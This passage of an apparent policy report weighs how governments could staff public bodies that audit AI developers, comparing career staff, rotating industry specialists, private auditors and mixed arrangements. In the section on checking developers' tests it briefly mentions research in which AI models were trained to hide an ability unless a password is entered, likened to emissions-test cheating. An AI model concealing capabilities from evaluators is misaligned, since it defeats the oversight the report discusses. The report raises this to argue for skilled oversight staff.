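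They ranked the fields by how "critical" the audits are. An audit is more critical if the product could badly harm outsiders, if its risks are uncertain, if checking the firm's claims is costly, or if the information is sensitive. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where it was critical and where a few firms dominated the market. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in designing the tests, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence while a public body checks the auditors. Radio devices could do less harm, and officials could not examine so many of them themselves.

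Stein and colleagues derive a procedure for governments from this pattern. Governments should first ask whether an audit is critical enough to need an auditor independent of the firm, and then who has the skills, staff and access to do it or could acquire them efficiently. Applied to AI, this procedure gives roughly the following division.

| Type of audit | What auditors examine | Who should do it |
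|---|---|---|
| Governance | How the developer manages risk, quality and data | Private auditors under public oversight |
| Security | Whether outsiders could steal or misuse models and data | Mostly private auditors under public oversight |
| Standard model tests | A model's answers to fixed sets of questions | Private auditors can do much of this |
| Tests of critical risks that need deep access | Whether experts can draw out dangerous abilities, sometimes by studying the model's internal workings | A public body, with outside experts it appoints |

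The recommendation for public testing depends on AI's risks being serious and uncertain. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that people dispute how serious they are.

A public body that did this work in the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees. By one estimate, gathering evidence about a single threat could take up to a dozen people. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each release two major models a year, and a team of 12 spends three months checking each model for each of four threats. This work would occupy 120 people full time. At roughly what the UK institute spends per employee, the $20 million a year in the House bill would pay for about 60 people. The $100 million that Obernolte thinks the American centre will eventually need would pay for about 310.

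Stein and colleagues describe how audits are done in other fields, but they did not measure how well those audits work, and existing practice can be a poor guide. Aviation ranks high for public involvement, yet the American regulator left much of the detailed checking of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's employees, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. Some of the study's measures are also crude, such as using the number of news search results to gauge how much the public cares about a risk.

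The staffing estimate is even rougher. Stein and colleagues scaled other regulators' staff to the size of the American AI industry, which was worth $25 billion in 2024 and has grown a great deal since. They accept that the industry's size may not match the demand for audits, so "hundreds" is best read as an order of magnitude. They also do not settle whether these people should have careers in government or short contracts.

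### A permanent professional corps

Supporters of a permanent corps can argue that some of the most useful knowledge in AI oversight is not available in any laboratory. An official who has followed a developer for five years knows which safety promises it kept and how it explained earlier problems. Officials who test several developers' models also learn how they compare, which no single developer fully knows. Much of this knowledge is confidential, so officials cannot legally use it in a job elsewhere. In Gailmard and Patty's model, people acquire this kind of expertise only if they are likely to keep their jobs.

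Continuous oversight also suits the way developers work. Ball notes that they update models almost weekly, so an inspection at release may reveal little about the product six months later. He concludes that overseers should focus on the whole company, including its research practices and internal processes, rather than individual models. Ball prefers private overseers, but his point also applies to public ones. Stein and colleagues report that in aviation and the life sciences, public bodies learned enough from continued access to information to write more standardised guidelines. Private auditors could then take over some of the work.

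The main difficulties are pay and outdated skills. A government could reduce the pay problem by reserving high salaries for the posts that need rare expertise. If 20 of 100 staff earned $300,000 and the rest $150,000, salaries would total $18 million, rather than the $30 million needed to pay everyone $300,000. The government could also require developers to run standard automated tests and submit the results, while officials checked a sample. Few models would be under review at any one time, and academics could advise on particular cases. On this view, only the people who supervise reviews and make the key decisions need to know as much as a laboratory's researchers.

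This argument is persuasive for lawyers, case managers and many inspectors, but checking a developer's tests probably takes more skill than it implies. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Researchers have likewise trained AI models to hide an ability unless the user enters a password. An official who can only confirm that the developer ran the right test would miss this kind of deception. The US Federal Aviation Administration relies heavily on manufacturers' own tests, but its certification service still employs more than 1,400 engineers, scientists, inspectors, test pilots and other experts.

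Outdated skills are harder to deal with. Permanent staff may keep running the tests they know best even after those tests stop revealing anything useful. Training can help, but the people best able to teach new methods mostly work for the developers.

### Tours of duty by industry specialists

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued for tours of duty at a House hearing listed for 22 July 2026 (House Science Committee, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science*, 2026). According to FedScoop, he said that people with the skills to test models could easily earn more in the private sector.

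Recruits give up far less pay for a tour than for a career. They arrive knowing how developers currently build and test models, and they can return to research before their skills become outdated.

Tours may also suit a period when government jobs seem less secure. GovExec (2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked Kratsios how he could reconcile a new drive to recruit technologists with the firing of others. Subramanyam thought the firings had made technologists nervous about working in government. Someone who plans to stay two years has less to lose from a sudden dismissal than someone planning a career, though the firings may well discourage both.

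The small number of developers makes tours riskier than in most industries, because many specialists would come from a developer whose models they have to test, and later return to one. A body can bar staff from working on a former employer's models. If it has 100 specialists drawn equally from four developers, 75 remain available for each developer's models. But in a team of eight, the only biologist may have come from the company whose model needs a biological test. The rule also doesn't cover a specialist's next employer, which may not be known yet.

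Short tours could make developers share less, too. A tester might study one company's unreleased model in detail and join its closest rival a year later. A confidentiality agreement would forbid disclosure, but it is hard to prove that someone has reused an idea. Where access is voluntary, a worried developer can show testers less. A compulsory wait before joining another developer would reassure companies but make recruitment harder still.

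Some projects may also outlast a tour. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the American centre. DualChem measures how much a model helps users with chemistry that could serve good or harmful purposes. The partnership began in February 2025, and DualChem, its first published test, appeared in October 2026. The work may have taken much less than those 20 months, but a specialist who arrived to start such a project could easily leave before anyone had used the results.

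### Private auditors under public supervision

A government could avoid part of the recruitment problem by using existing expertise outside both government and the developers. Gardhouse and colleagues compare the EU's AI Office with METR, a private organisation that tests AI models. METR employs 30 people and works almost entirely on the risks of AI agents, a much narrower remit than the AI Office's. Scale AI's role in DualChem is another example of outside expertise.

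Ball proposes that governments authorise and oversee several private bodies to certify that developers meet a heightened standard of care. Developers that chose to take part would gain protection from certain lawsuits for damages when customers misused their models. The private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Ball thinks a central government regulator would adapt too slowly during the transition to advanced AI, and that governments should let different approaches compete because nobody knows which is best. Private bodies could also pay salaries closer to those in industry and hire without civil service procedures.

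Competition could make certifiers lenient, because a developer might choose the one with the weakest requirements. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this. But Stein and colleagues warn that auditors chosen by the firms they audit have a reason to be lenient, so that the firms will choose them again. This fits the factory inspections in which auditors found fewer violations when the factory paid them. Outside experts can also have other conflicts of interest. For example, Meta, which develops advanced models, bought 49 per cent of Scale AI in 2025.

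Another weakness of Ball's design is that it is voluntary, so a reckless developer could stay out, though it could still be sued. If a developer joined and its certifier was careless, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the model might be unable to recover damages from the developer.

A public body could remove much of auditors' incentive to be lenient by choosing who audits each developer and paying them from a compulsory industry fee. Stein and colleagues similarly recommend a mix of public money and industry fees. The body would still need staff who could recognise a poor audit. If one auditor passed every model it examined for six years, somebody would have to notice and work out whether the models were safe or the auditor was careless. Private auditing therefore reduces the number of technical staff a government needs, but makes a small group of long-serving supervisors more valuable.

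### A permanent core with rotating specialists

The fourth proposal matches length of service to the task. Keeping case records and inspecting developers both require staff continuity, because a record is much more useful to someone who knows why colleagues asked for it, and an inspector has to compare what a developer does now with what it did before.

Career staff may be most needed in enforcement. The European Commission fined the chipmaker Intel in 2009 for abusing its market position, and the final judgment on that decision came in 2024. If every official on the case had served two years, the team would have turned over about seven times. An AI developer that faces a large fine will probably fight it just as hard.

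Test design depends more on recent experience. Scale AI's head of policy told FedScoop that models learn from widely distributed tests, so governments need tests that models have not been trained on. Designers must therefore keep replacing tests and know what the newest models can do. Investigating a serious incident requires both kinds of knowledge, because investigators must understand the model and know what the developer previously told the government about it.

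This example uses invented figures to show the trade-off between the two. An oversight body has 100 specialists, all hired from laboratories at evenly spaced dates. Each needs six months to learn the job, and their knowledge of laboratory methods stays current for two years after they arrive.

| | All serve two years | All serve eight years | Half serve two years, half eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still learning the job | 25% | 6% | 16% |
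| Laboratory knowledge current | 100% | 25% | 63% |
| Trained and current | 75% | 19% | 47% |
| Already there three years ago | 0% | 63% | 31% |
| New recruits needed each year | 50 | 12 or 13 | About 31 |

The even split keeps more than half of the staff current, and about 31 people remember a case from three years earlier. A body that wanted only half its staff to be current could put just a third of its employees on two-year terms. Putting everyone on two-year terms would also require recruiting 50 people a year from a few companies.

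The answer depends on how quickly laboratory knowledge goes out of date. The next table shows the percentage of staff whose knowledge is current at any one time.

| How long knowledge stays current | All serve two years | All serve eight years | Half serve two years, half eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Two years | 100% | 25% | 63% |
| One year | 50% | 13% | 31% |
| Six months | 25% | 6% | 16% |

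If knowledge lasts only one year, the percentages of staff who are both trained and current fall to 25, 6 and 16. One-year tours would raise the share to half, but the body would have to replace all 100 specialists every year. If knowledge lasts only six months, the share is zero even with one-year tours, because recruits' knowledge expires just as they finish learning the job. Short tours therefore help when the field changes moderately fast, but not when it changes very fast. When change is very fast, a body gains more from continuing access to new models than from any change to its contracts.

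The illustration somewhat understates what long-serving staff know, because it assumes they learn nothing new about models after they arrive. Suppose each eight-year specialist spent a short period at a university or independent research group after four years, and this made their knowledge current for another two years. The share with current knowledge would rise from 25 to 50 per cent, if we ignore the time away. Regularly testing unreleased models might have a similar effect.

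A mixed body still needs technical people in its permanent core. Lawyers and administrators alone could not tell when a visiting specialist had made a mistake or gone easy on a former employer. Pay may also cause resentment, since a specialist on $300,000 might report to a permanent manager who earns less than $200,000.

The evidence for this arrangement is indirect. The state forecasting study tested a mix of political and career officials, not of long-serving and short-term staff. The IAEA comes closer, because it keeps some inspectors for decades while others leave after a few years, but its inspectors are not choosing between public service and jobs that pay several times more. The mix still seems the best of the four proposals for a body that does its own testing, mainly because it fails less badly if an assumption proves wrong. The body would have a core of staff who know its cases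 if skills become outdated more slowly than expected, and regular recruits if they become outdated faster.

### Whether staff could withstand pressure without a statute and secure funds

The right staff may uncover problems that a government or a developer would prefer to hide. Tenure protection helps them resist only some kinds of pressure.

| Form of pressure | Does tenure protection help? | What would help more |
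|---|---|---|
| The government dismisses a tester over an unwelcome result | Yes, but an appeal may take more than a year | Quick, independent appeals |
| It moves testers to other work or closes their team | Very little | A statute that gives the body specific duties |
| It stops publishing results | No | A legal duty to publish |
| It cuts the budget | No | Fees, or funding guaranteed for several years |
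| A developer stops providing its models | No | A legal right of access |

Enforcement at the EPA fell under Anne Gorsuch even though most of the agency's staff kept their jobs. A small testing body is even more vulnerable, because moving three senior people can remove much of its leadership without dismissing anyone. The White House reportedly plans to do this at the American centre. The House bill would make the centre harder to close but would not guarantee its budget or the publication of its results.

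Career staff might try to resist by going public, as three EPA employees did. This is riskier at a body that depends on developers to grant access voluntarily, because a tester who leaked a suppressed result might also reveal a company's confidential information, and other developers might then stop cooperating. Legal protection for whistleblowers who report to Congress or an inspector general would reduce that risk, though it would not make anyone act on the report.

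Secure funding is probably as important as tenure. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives its top score for resources only to policies that guarantee substantial, ring-fenced, long-term funding and include plans to recruit, train and retain experts. The score reflects a judgement about good design, not evidence that regulators with these resources perform better. But it makes sense to require both, because a retention plan will do little to keep experts if their salaries may not be funded next year.

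Outside allies could partly make up for a missing statute, as they did for the agencies Carpenter studied. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press, and members of both parties on the House Science Committee want to increase its funding. But a company that the centre tests is an uncertain ally, because it may withdraw its support after a damaging report. The centre would be safer if security officials, scientists, insurers and businesses that buy AI services also relied on its results.

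An oversight body short of money may let AI systems do more of its reviewing. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) uses a formal model to show how this could make political misuse easier. Governments that use AI for administrative decisions need fixed criteria and records to defend its unpredictable outputs. A later government inherits those criteria and can learn exactly what passes review. Officials who wanted to favour a developer could, for example, help revise its safety plan until the system approved it. In an agency staffed by people, they would have to persuade many staff members to interpret the rules selectively and give consistent reasons, which is slower and more likely to leak.

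Peterson also finds that, once a system deters obvious violations, making it both easier to audit and more standardised can increase the danger. The model has not been tested against real cases and concerns public administration in general, not AI oversight. Still, it gives some reason to keep several people involved in each important decision, even if software could do the work faster. Staff on short contracts could provide some of that protection, but only if they can refuse an improper request without losing their jobs or their chance of the next one.

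A body without a statute can still take some precautions. It can stagger contracts so that no team leaves at once, assign each developer's file to at least two people, and record why testers reached a conclusion, including any disagreement among them. These steps would not stop a determined government from closing the body or hiding its findings, but a later government could use what remained to rebuild it.
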